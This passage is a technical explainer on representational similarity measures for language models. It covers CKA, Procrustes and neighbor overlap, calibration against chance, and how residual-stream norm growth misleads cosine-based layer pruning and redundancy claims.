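where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator also equals the sum of products of matching entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, the tables of dot products between all pairs of inputs. CKA is therefore itself a cosine, taken between two lists of $n^2$ dot products.

Centering is essential here because every dot product would otherwise contain the squared norm of the mean vector. Under the mean-plus-content model, two unrelated sets with energy ratio ρ would score at least $1/(1+\rho^2)$ without centering. For GPT-2's layer 6, where ρ is estimated at 0.66, this minimum is 0.70.

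Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes a distance between every pair of inputs within each set and takes the rank correlation of the two lists. Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

$$d^2 = \min_Q \|X-YQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*,$$

where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Nearest-neighbor overlap finds each input's $k$ nearest neighbors in both sets and averages the fraction that they share.

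The scores respond differently when one of the two sets changes:

| Score | Same vector added to all inputs | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Other invertible linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | no effect | can change it |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | no effect | no effect | no effect | can change it |
| RSA with cosine distance, uncentered | can change it | no effect | no effect | can change it |
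| Procrustes distance, centered | no effect | no effect | can change it | can change it |
| Neighbor overlap with Euclidean distance | no effect | no effect | no effect | can change it |

RSA scores also stay the same when the order of the distances doesn't change, and neighbor overlap stays the same when each input keeps the same set of neighbors. RSA with correlation distance is an exception to the rotation column, because correlation distance subtracts each vector's average coordinate, which depends on the axes.

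Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, gives the same score after any invertible linear map of the hidden states. This invariance seems desirable because the next layer's weights could undo such a map. However, Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score with this invariance gives the same result for all full-rank sets with at least as many coordinates as inputs, because a linear map can turn any such set into any other. A model with 2,304 coordinates would need more than 2,304 inputs before the score could distinguish between full-rank sets.

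Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the relative size of directions is meaningful because it is consistent across the image networks they trained. This argument is weaker for language models, whose largest directions often have little to do with the property under study.

### How CKA weights directions

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of the principal components of each set:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\kappa_j\,(a_i\cdot b_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\kappa_j^2}}.$$

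Here $\lambda_i$ and $\kappa_j$ are proportional to the variances along the components of $X$ and $Y$. The unit vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$ list the inputs' positions along those components, so $(a_i\cdot b_j)^2$ is a squared correlation. A direction that both sets share counts in proportion to its squared variance.

Suppose each set has one direction of variance 100 and 99 directions of variance 1. If the sets share the large direction and are unrelated in all the others, then with many inputs

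$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2+99} = 0.990.$$

The sets look nearly identical even though they share only one of their 100 directions. If they instead share the 99 small directions and differ only in the large one, CKA is $99/10{,}099$, or 0.01.

As with cosines between single pairs, a direction can dominate CKA with far less than half of the variance.

Procrustes distance weights directions by variance instead of squared variance. In the example, the squared distance per input would be 398 if nothing aligned, but it is 198 when only the large direction matches and 200 when only the small ones do, so both cases look about half aligned. Neighbor overlap is less misleading when only the large direction matches. Close neighbors have similar positions along that direction, so the 99 unrelated directions determine which inputs are closest. With 1,000 normally distributed inputs and $k=10$,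 a rough calculation gives an overlap of a few percent, compared with 1% by chance.

Centering therefore removes constant outlier dimensions from all these scores but leaves variable ones, whose variance counts squared in CKA.

This weighting complicates claims about layers. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) computes CKA between all pairs of layers in 13 language models, using mean-pooled texts, and interprets high values as functional equivalence. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 26 of the 27 adjacent pairs (96%) scored at least 0.8, compared with 125 of the 351 non-adjacent pairs (36%). The paper concludes from the raw counts that non-adjacent similarity is far more prevalent. In Gemma-2-2B, all 325 pairs passed the threshold, including the first layer with the last, so the threshold cannot identify which layers are interchangeable. A few high-variance directions that persist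 through the residual stream could produce this result, although the counts alone do not show that they did.

Usama and Jung also tested the idea by removing half of the layers, keeping one from each group of similar layers, and briefly retraining. On 12 of the 13 models, this gave lower perplexity than ShortGPT, a method that removes the layers that change their input least. This is evidence that grouping similar layers is useful for compression, but it is weaker evidence for CKA, because the method grouped layers by cosine similarity in nine of the models.

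### One extreme input

By 2022, researchers had used CKA to compare architectures, study forgetting and decide which layers change in training. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed how easily the score can mislead. They copied a set of representations, moved some of the points a distance $c$ in one direction, and calculated CKA between the original and the copy as $c$ grows. When only one point $\hat x$ moves, the limit is

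$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{P}, \qquad P = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio $P$ is an effective number of directions. It is 1 when one direction holds all the variance and $d$ when $d$ directions share it equally. With 10,000 inputs, $P=100$ and a point of typical norm, the limit is 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points are identical in both sets.

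Massive activations move one point in this way. Suppose a layer has 1,000 tokens of norm 1, spread evenly over 500 directions, and the next layer changes only the first token, giving it norm 100 in a new direction. CKA between the two layers is about 0.03. Between later layers that all contain the extreme token, CKA stays above 0.999 even if the other 999 tokens become completely unrelated. A plot of CKA between layers would show a sharp break followed by a block of near-identical layers, both caused by the first token. Davari and colleagues cite a similar finding in large image models, where a few dominant data points caused a block of high CKA among the later layers.

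Their result also covers groups of points. If a plane already separates two classes, moving one class further away leaves the same classifier working with the same margin, but CKA can fall sharply. Fine-tuning for classification might move classes apart in this way.

Davari and colleagues cite earlier experiments that show the opposite failure, in which removing low-variance components barely changed CKA even when simple classifiers trained on the representations became significantly less accurate. They also developed an optimization procedure that raises or lowers CKA without noticeably changing a network's outputs. A high or low CKA value alone therefore doesn't show how the model's function changed, or whether it changed at all.

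### Similarity between sets of pure noise

Unrelated sets can also have high CKA simply because there are too few inputs. With two inputs, centering puts their hidden states at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin, so CKA is exactly 1 for any two sets, as long as the two inputs have different hidden states in each set.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this inflation grows with the width of the model. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent noise with unit variance in every coordinate, the expected squared size of their cross-covariance is

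$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the numbers of coordinates. Each covariance between two coordinates is close to zero, but there are $d_x d_y$ of them, and squaring stops them from canceling. The resulting CKA is roughly $d/n$ when $d$ is much smaller than $n$.

The same calculation for directions of unequal variance gives a chance level of about

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{P}{n+P}$$

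if both sets have participation ratio $P$. The effective number of directions therefore matters more than the nominal width:

| Number of inputs | $P=50$ | $P=500$ | $P=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, a 2024 study of image models, linear CKA needed about 10,000 images to stabilize. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which replaces the dot product with a function that is large only for nearby inputs, needed about 30,000.

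Neighbor overlap has a much lower chance level, $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on width. For ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs it is 0.01.

Chance similarity may explain a puzzling result in *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), which reports a mean CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialized language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture. But they used 800 problems, and at that sample size, noise spread evenly over 3,584 coordinates would already score 0.82. Some of the similarity could still be genuine, since the random models received the same inputs. However, when Gröger and colleagues passed shared inputs through unrelated random networks, raw CKA rose with width while their corrected score stayed at zero.

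#### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the data:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one set, so that each input meets a random other input, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ at the 95th percentile of all these scores, including the original.
4. Report $\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$.

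A raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.82 becomes 0.17. Identical sets still score 1.

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more layer pairs, so their best match tends to be higher by chance. The calibration accounts for this by applying the same shuffle to all layers and recording the best match each time.

Gröger and colleagues used the method to retest the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. They compared language and vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and texts, with 204 model pairs in total. For each score, they correlated similarity to the vision models with the capability of the language model:

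| Score | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Every pair of models remained more similar than chance. The evidence that global similarity increases with capability largely disappeared, although 0.45 is still a moderate correlation. The unbiased estimator already corrects for width, so its drop from 0.65 to −0.01 suggests that choosing the best layer produced much of its apparent trend.

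The neighbor result held after calibration, but CKA with a narrow RBF kernel no longer showed alignment. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, their representations become more similar in which inputs are neighbors, but not in the distances between inputs. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shuffling removes only the similarity that arises without any relation between the sets. In the example with one shared direction of variance 100, the score would remain near 0.99, because shuffling destroys that shared direction too and the threshold is low. Similarity caused by a nuisance factor that affects both sets in the same way, such as text length in two language models, also remains. The method also assumes that inputs are interchangeable, which tokens from the same text are not, so token-level comparisons need restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping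 of tokens.

### Deleting the largest coordinates first

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined CKA with a correction for outlier dimensions. They corrupted Wikipedia text in six ways, including typos, random token substitutions and shuffled tokens, and compared GPT-2's hidden states for the clean and corrupted versions at each layer. Before computing CKA, they ranked the coordinates by variance on the clean text and deleted the top five from both sets of hidden states.

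This step may also remove much of the effect of massive activations, because a coordinate that is extreme on a single token has a high variance. But the ranking uses only the clean text, so any new high-variance coordinate that a corruption creates stays in the corrupted set and can lower CKA by itself.

Deleting the large direction also raises the CKA expected by chance. In the two-set example, the participation ratio is 3.9 with that direction and 99 without it. With 128 inputs, matching the 128 tokens to which Chan and colleagues cut their sequences, the chance CKA would rise from 0.03 to 0.44. Calibration therefore matters more for a high score after deletion than for one before it.

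CKA was lowest for typos and random character changes and stayed comparatively high for shuffling. Chan and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven because character changes split words into different tokens. The 50th token of the corrupted text may then correspond to a different part of the original, and cutting both texts to 128 tokens does not realign them. Only substitution and shuffling keep the tokens in matching positions. Their output measurements support this caution. When 30% of the characters or tokens were changed, the average loss per token was 7.2 for character changes and 8.6 for random token substitutions, even though character changes had the lower CKA.

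### A shift that all inputs share

When two sets have matching coordinates, the average squared movement of the inputs splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|y_i-x_i\|^2 = \|\mu_Y-\mu_X\|^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|v_i-u_i\|^2,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the content components before and after the change. The first part is a shift that all inputs share, and the second is movement relative to the mean. Linear CKA centers each set separately, so it cannot detect the first part at any size.

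This matters for *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026), which used CKA to measure how instructions at the start of a conversation change a model's hidden states. The study tested 17 models with 20 instructions and 100 queries, and counted the share of layers where CKA with the uninstructed model fell below 0.95. Persona instructions pushed 50% of layers below that threshold on average, while safety instructions did so for 7%, about the same as minimal instructions at 5%. The paper concludes that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them.

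The study has good controls. Minimal instructions serve as a placebo, the persona and safety instructions have similar average lengths (14 and 15 tokens), and comparing a model with itself avoids the problem of unmatched coordinates. But if a safety instruction added nearly the same vector to the hidden state of every token in a query, CKA would stay close to 1, while a linear classifier could still recognize the type of instruction at every layer, as Usama and Chang found. Their evidence is therefore compatible with a large effect that all tokens share. Measuring $\|\mu_Y-\mu_X\|$ at each layer would test this directly.

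CKA also responds weakly to small movements. Usama and Chang prove that if centered hidden states $X$ move by $E$, then, up to smaller terms,

$$1-\mathrm{CKA} \le \frac{2\|E\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F} = 2\varepsilon^2\sqrt{P}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\|E\|_F}{\|X\|_F}.$$

With $P=4$, moving the hidden states by 10% of their overall size lowers CKA by at most about 0.04, too little to cross the 0.95 threshold.

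Because the leading term is quadratic, $E$ and $-E$ lower CKA by nearly the same amount. Usama and Chang found a correlation of 0.997 between the layer-by-layer CKA profiles of safety instructions and of an instruction lifting all restrictions, and inferred that the two engage almost identical computational pathways. But two instructions that push hidden states in opposite directions would also have matching profiles, so the correlation shows only that the amount of change follows a similar pattern across layers.

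### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning raises the same issue, and the coordinates may also no longer match. To check whether they do, a researcher can use Procrustes alignment to find the best rotation on half of the inputs, then apply it to the other half. If the rotation barely reduces the distance there, the coordinates have probably kept their roles. Testing the rotation on the same inputs used to find it would be misleading, because a rotation in thousands of dimensions can fit a few hundred inputs by chance.

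Kaplan and colleagues' experiment on invented facts had good controls. By comparing training conditions, they separated the 5% drift common to all of them from the extra 6 points that came with names resembling real ones. But average drift does not distinguish a shift shared by all the hidden states from movement relative to one another. The common 5% could be mostly a shared shift, which would leave the relations between states intact. The extra 6 points fit the proposed interference between similar names better if they come from relative movement. Measuring the two kinds of movement separately would test both ideas. CKA alone would miss the shared shift and could also miss interference confined to low-variance directions.

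The same split would clarify the GRPO result, where cosine drift was 0.51 at layer 28. If calibrated CKA at that layer stayed near 1 with the outlier dimensions removed, most of the drift would probably come from a shared shift or a rotation, and the inputs would have kept roughly the same arrangement relative to one another. If CKA fell well below 1, training would have changed that arrangement.

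If massive activations emerge between two early training checkpoints, as they do in Pythia 410M, the first token alone could bring CKA computed over tokens close to zero.

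## Norm growth with depth

Rescaling all hidden states by the same factor changes the Euclidean distances between them but not their CKA or cosine similarity. In most language models, hidden states have much larger norms in late layers than in early ones, so the same angle between two of them corresponds to a larger distance in late layers. Cosine comparisons between layers instead make late changes look smaller, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

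### Why the residual stream grows

Most current language models use the pre-norm design, which normalizes the input to each attention step and feed-forward network but not the residual stream itself. Nothing rescales the sum of a hidden state $h$ and an update $f$, whose squared norm is

$$\|h+f\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h\cdot f + \|f\|^2.$$

The norm of the residual stream $h$ shrinks only if the update $f$ points far enough against it. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of coordinates are nearly orthogonal, so an update unrelated to $h$ increases the norm.

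The norm of the residual stream grows with the square root of the number of layers if the updates are orthogonal and equal in size, and linearly if they are equal in size and point in the same direction. It grows exponentially if the size of each update is a fixed fraction of the current norm. Because normalization removes the stream's norm from each layer's input, later layers can produce these larger updates only if their weights are larger or they respond more strongly to their inputs.

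### Growth in trained models

Measurements from 2023 drew attention to exponential growth of the norm with depth. In GPT2-XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the norm rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, nearly a fivefold increase. The same rate over all 48 layers would multiply the norm by $1.045^{48}\approx 8.3$. The norm grew faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models and fell in some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia.

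Much of the growth in GPT2-XL seems to come from its weights. The attention weights that write to the stream grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs of the feed-forward networks grow exponentially with depth, even for random inputs of a fixed size. This is evidence against the explanation that updates grow because the stream accumulates more features and so activates more neurons. But the random inputs produce much larger outputs than real hidden states do, so only the rate of growth matches.

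It is less clear why training would produce such weights. The favored explanation in 2023 was that normalization makes old information hard to erase. To cancel a vector $v$, a layer has to write $-v$ at the right scale, but normalization removes the stream's scale from the layer's input. It is easier to write new information slightly larger each time, so that old information becomes a smaller share of the stream. At 4.5% growth per layer, an update that starts at 30% of the stream's norm is only 8% of it thirty layers later. Models do cancel massive activations near the end of the network, but those values hardly vary between inputs, so a layer can learn the right amount to subtract.

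Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, propose instead that the growth encodes depth. In 16 models, they found that the learned gains in the normalization steps change steadily from layer to layer. In Llama 2 7B, the gains grow in size and rotate along an arc of about 143°. However, a gain multiplies the vector after normalization has removed the stream's norm. The result therefore shows that layers scale their inputs according to depth, but not that they use the stream's norm to determine their depth.

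Norm growth varies between models. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, report that the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers they analyzed. They also give per-layer factors of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326. These cannot be constant rates, because at 1.326 per layer the norm in Qwen3-8B-Base would grow 4.4-fold in about five of the model's 36 layers.

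The choice of layers also matters. Adler and colleagues found that the norm of the common mean vector grows about 11-fold over GPT-2's layers, from 35 to 379, and about 17-fold over Gemma-2's, from 25 to 424. These are norms of an average vector, not average norms of individual vectors, but they also cover the ends of the network. In GPT-2, most of the increase comes after layer 7, where the mean vector's norm is only 59.

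Several designs limit the growth. Srivastava and Kanan describe four of them:

- Layer-Norm Scaling multiplies the normalized input of each block in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$.
- Peri-Norm normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream.
- Attention Residuals replaces the plain sum with a learned combination that keeps the norm bounded.
- Hyper-Connections splits the stream into several parallel streams, and a later version constrains how they mix so that their size stays stable.

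Srivastava and Kanan's design, LayerRoPE, does the reverse. It reduces each block's input and amplifies its output, which gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model's residual stream 4 to 100 times the variance, or 2 to 10 times the scale. They estimate that it reaches the loss of the ordinary pre-norm model with 3.4 times less computation. A large residual-stream norm is therefore not a defect in itself. Because designs vary, raw distances from two models have no common unit, even if the models have the same number of layers.

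### Euclidean distances that grow at a fixed angle

Two hidden states of norm 100 at an angle of 60° are 100 apart. If both grow by 4.5% per layer for 48 layers and the angle stays the same, they end up 827 apart. Their distance would rise exponentially with depth, and someone reading a plot of it could easily conclude that the model increasingly separates the two inputs.

*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* found this kind of expansion in real models. Raw Euclidean distances between prompts generally increased with depth, whether the prompts were meaningful, unrelated or made of random tokens, so the expansion could not be a sign that the model was processing their meaning. Centered cosine distance on the same hidden states did show differences between topics and meanings. The cosine was needed as well as the centering because the content components that remain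 after subtracting the mean can also grow with depth, and the cosine removes their scale.

A second set of measurements also suggests that distances grow with depth because norms do. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last token's hidden state across different prompts. Pairwise distances increase over the layers, but the average cosine stays roughly constant, at about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in the Pythia model. If the cosine does not change, only the norm can make the distance grow. The result does not extend to tokens within one prompt, whose cosines can rise with depth because they draw on the same context.

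Norm differences at a single layer can also make distance a poor predictor of the model's output. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) correlates the distance between two hidden states with the divergence between the model's predictions from them. For identical tokens, Euclidean and angular distance both correlated more strongly with that divergence at greater depth. For different tokens, the correlation for Euclidean distance varied between negative and absent. The paper attributes this to fluctuations in the norm that affect the distance but are mostly unrelated to the predictions.

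### Cosines that rise because the stream is long

Suppose a layer's update is orthogonal to the hidden state it receives, and that the norm grows by a factor $g$. The old hidden state is then one side of a right triangle and the new one is the hypotenuse, so

$$\cos(h_{\ell-1},h_\ell)=\frac{\|h_{\ell-1}\|}{\|h_\ell\|}=\frac{1}{g}.$$

If the stream's norm grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer, as in GPT2-XL, and each update is orthogonal to the stream, the cosine between consecutive layers is $1/1.045$, or 0.957. The update has $\sqrt{1.045^2-1}$, or 30%, of the stream's norm, even though the cosine is close to 1. If every update is also orthogonal to all the earlier ones, the cosine across ten layers is $1.045^{-10}$, or about 0.64. Each layer turns the stream by 17°, but ten layers turn it by only 50° because each turn is in a new direction.

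Suppose each layer of a model adds an update of the same size, orthogonal to all earlier ones, and the initial vector counts as part of the first update. The cosine between layers $\ell$ and $m$ is then $\sqrt{\ell/m}$, which is 0.71 between layers 1 and 2, 0.954 between layers 10 and 11, and 0.98 between layers 27 and 28. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* uses a threshold of 0.95 to classify late layers as idle, and gives layers 23 to 28 of one model as an example. That threshold would classify every layer after the tenth in the hypothetical model as idle, though each adds as much new information as the first. The real layers may still be idle, but passing the threshold is not enough to show that they are.

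CKA has the same problem. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, combine the CKA values for all pairs of layers into one number. Their formula simplifies to

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\,\bar s},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\bar s$ is the mean CKA over all pairs of different layers. If all layers are identical, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1, and if they are unrelated, it is $L$. For updates that are uncorrelated with one another and share the same covariance, CKA between layers $\ell$ and $m$ is $\ell/m$, and its mean over all pairs is exactly one half. The effective depth is then

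$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is always below 2. A 32-layer model in which every layer writes something entirely new would have an effective depth of 1.94.

Gahtan and colleagues call this a reference for maximally diverse updates, but it is not an upper limit, since it assumes all updates have the same size. Larger late updates make the late states less like the early ones, which raises the effective depth. For a 48-layer model with orthogonal updates, the same formula gives an effective depth of 2.75 if the updates grow so that the norm rises by 4.5% per layer, compared with 1.96 if they are equal in size.

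Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 models on 10,000 passages of web text, and 15 were between 20% and 44% below the reference. The gap remained when they matched the sizes of the updates, but it changed sign when they also matched the correlations between updates. Real layers therefore partly repeat one another. However, untrained models with random weights had effective depths in the same range, so the low overall effective depth comes mostly from the architecture. Training raised the effective depth of Llama-3.1-8B from about 1.1 to 1.5 and lowered that of Qwen3.5-2B from about 1.5 to 1.1. High similarity between the layers of an untrained network cannot show learned redundancy, because the network has learned nothing.

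### Are layers with high cosines redundant?

The claim that such layers are redundant became influential through pruning, which removes parts of a trained model to make it smaller. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by its Block Influence,

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(h_{\ell-1},h_\ell)\right],$$

averaged over tokens. They interpret a low score as a sign that the layer contributes little, and remove the layers with the lowest scores. If updates are orthogonal to the stream, Block Influence is $1-1/g$, so the method removes the layers where the stream grows most slowly.

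Men and colleagues observed that a layer's input and output tend to be more similar in pre-norm models than in post-norm models, which normalize the stream after each addition. They concluded that deep layers in pre-norm models may matter less. But the accumulating norm would raise the cosine similarity even if those layers mattered just as much.

Their stronger evidence comes from the pruned models. With about a quarter of each model removed, Llama 2 13B kept 91.6% of its average score on 13 benchmarks and Llama 2 7B kept 86.3%. The losses varied widely between tasks. On XSum, a summary-writing test, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 19.4 to 0.67 and Baichuan2-7B's fell from 20.8 to 0.04. Removing five of the 32 layers from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B left its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU unchanged at 43.17 but raised its perplexity from 8.03 to 11.42, so those layers still mattered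 for predicting text.

Men and colleagues also compared Block Influence with other ways of ranking layers. Relative Magnitude, the size of a layer's update divided by the norm of its output, did almost as well. This result is only weak independent support for the cosine, because the two measures are closely related. When a layer's update is orthogonal to its input, Relative Magnitude equals the sine of the angle between input and output, which ranks individual hidden states in the same order as one minus the cosine.

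*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) measures the angle between the hidden states before and after every block of $n$ consecutive layers, for a chosen $n$, and removes the block with the smallest angle. In the imaginary model with equal orthogonal updates, the cosine across eight layers is 0.71 starting from layer 8 and 0.87 starting from layer 24. The angle shrinks with depth, so the rule would always choose the latest available block, regardless of what its layers did.

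The paper also proposes a simpler method that doesn't compare hidden states: it removes the deepest layers except the last one, then briefly retrains the model to repair the damage. Men and colleagues found that models pruned from the deepest layer first, without retraining, did well on MMLU but had relatively poor perplexity. Some late layers can therefore be unnecessary for certain tasks, but successfully pruning them does not show that cosine similarity identifies which ones.

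Any ranking of layers by depth has to treat the final layer as an exception. In Llama 2 7B, removing it raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Men and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their mathematical argument that deeper layers are more redundant. Removing only that layer's feed-forward network raised perplexity to 12.35, so they suggest that this network works as part of the step that turns hidden states into word scores.

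Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested how well the cosine score predicts the effect of removing a layer. They removed one layer at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured performance on ten datasets. Removing layers that changed the hidden state more tended to cause larger losses, but the correlation between the cosine score and the change in performance was only −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, which corresponds to 21%, 5% and 2% of the variance. They excluded the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important, so these correlations measure how well the cosine distinguishes among the middle layers.

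The cosine can be a very poor measure of a layer's relevance. OLMo's layer 16 is one of the less relevant layers by its cosine score, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets and left the model no better than chance on the ARC Challenge set of science questions.

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but a random ranking of 28 layers would do so in 96.4%. The share of cases they classed as substantial errors, 53.6%, is more useful.

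They also prove that for any dataset of distinct texts and any cosine distance above zero, some transformer has perfect accuracy but drops to zero accuracy when a layer with exactly that distance is removed. In their construction, later layers amplify the small change that layer makes, and other layers make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer. So a high cosine similarity alone can't guarantee that a layer can be removed without losing accuracy. How often trained models contain layers that make small but necessary changes is an empirical question, but the OLMo result is evidence that some do.

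Which layers can be removed also depends on the task. In OLMo, removing layer 14 lowered performance by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but by only about 1% on a programming dataset. The cosine profile looked nearly the same on all datasets, which had led earlier researchers to conclude that a layer's importance hardly depends on the task. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* cites a similar 2026 finding by Kim and colleagues that the layers identified as redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to select them.

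Hinostroza and colleagues therefore rank layers by how much accuracy the model loses without them. With this ranking, Llama-3-8B kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, after losing 22% of its layers. When layers were pruned by cosine similarity, accuracy dropped after fewer removals, which previous work had interpreted as evidence that reasoning needs nearly all the layers. The choice of metric can make a model seem to need more or fewer layers than it does.

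Gahtan and colleagues make the same distinction for the whole network. The effective depth they measure is 3% to 5% of the nominal depth in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Pruning studies typically remove 25% to 50% of the layers, far fewer than the 95% that should be removable if effective depth counted the layers in use. Effective depth also did worse than Block Influence at choosing individual layers to prune.

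### Removing the scale

Researchers have three common ways to remove the effect of norm growth. Unit normalization divides each hidden state by its norm before measuring the distance. Relative displacement divides the distance by the norm of the starting state, $\|y-x\|/\|x\|$. The third method applies the model's own normalization step to both states first, so that the distance is between vectors that a layer would receive as input.

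The first two give different results for simple changes:

| Change from $x$ to $y$ | Euclidean distance | Distance after unit normalization | Relative displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm doubles from 100 to 200, same direction | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60° turn at norm 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° turn at norm 827 | 827 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal update of size 30 at norm 100 | 30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
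| Orthogonal update of size 30 at norm 827 | 30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Unit normalization works well when the question is about direction. The squared distance between two normalized vectors is $2(1-\cos)$, so it contains the same information as their cosine and has the same problem with a shared mean vector. To correct for both norm growth and the shared mean, a researcher has to subtract each layer's mean vector before normalizing.

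Relative displacement is useful for comparing the size of an update with what was already in the stream. It cannot distinguish a doubling of the norm from a 60° turn. It also depends on the direction of the comparison, because going from norm 100 to 200 gives 1.0 and going back gives 0.5.

The last two rows of the table show a limit of both corrections. A layer that writes the same update to a stream with a larger norm will seem to do less. The corrected values accurately reflect how far the layer turns the stream, but they are misleading as a measure of how much it computes. The size and direction of the update itself are more informative about the layer's computation.

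Applying the model's own normalization gives vectors closest to the next layer's input. If all the learned gains were 1, RMSNorm would be equivalent to unit normalization multiplied by $\sqrt d$, which is 48 in Gemma 2 2B. In practice, the learned gains enlarge some coordinates and shrink others, so a small gain on an outlier dimension can reduce its influence.

This method can reintroduce the growth, because gains often rise with depth. For example, if the gains averaged 0.2 at an early layer and 0.5 at a late one, the same angle would produce a distance 2.5 times as large at the late layer. Comparisons across depth should therefore use the same gains for every layer or divide distances by each layer's typical gain. Using the final layer's gains everywhere is consistent, but the distances then reflect how the output step would scale an intermediate state, not how the next layer scales it.

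*Beyond Scalars* multiplies the displacement $v$ between two hidden states by the output matrix $W_U$, but the resulting distance, $\|W_Uv\|$, still scales with $v$. If the two states keep the same directions while their norms grow eightfold, this distance also grows eightfold. Applying the final normalization to each state before taking the difference would prevent this.

### Separating norm from direction

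A possible objection to all these corrections is that the norm may carry information. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* concludes that the signal about correct answers lies mainly in the magnitude of the movement, because Euclidean movement outperforms cosine movement in the Qwen3 models. Normalizing the hidden states could therefore remove the signal a researcher is looking for.

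However, the magnitude of a movement is not the same as the norm of a hidden state. The squared distance between two states at an angle $\theta$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$\|y-x\|^2=(\|y\|-\|x\|)^2+2\|x\|\|y\|(1-\cos\theta).$$

The first part is the change in norm. The second comes from the change in direction, but it also grows with the norms. For states of norm 100 and 130 at an angle of 30°, the distance is 66, and the change in norm accounts for 21% of the squared distance. A large Euclidean distance can come from a change in norm, a large change in direction, or a small change in direction between states with large norms. Using the three quantities as separate predictors would show which of them is related to correct answers.

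It is better to report changes in norm and direction separately, as $\log(\|y\|/\|x\|)$ and $\theta$. The logarithm makes equal growth factors count equally at every depth, and the log ratios of successive layers sum to the total log ratio. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) records the norm and the angle between consecutive hidden states separately. It also passes each intermediate state through the final normalization and output step to see how well that state predicts the next token. This can show whether a change in direction comes with a change in the prediction.

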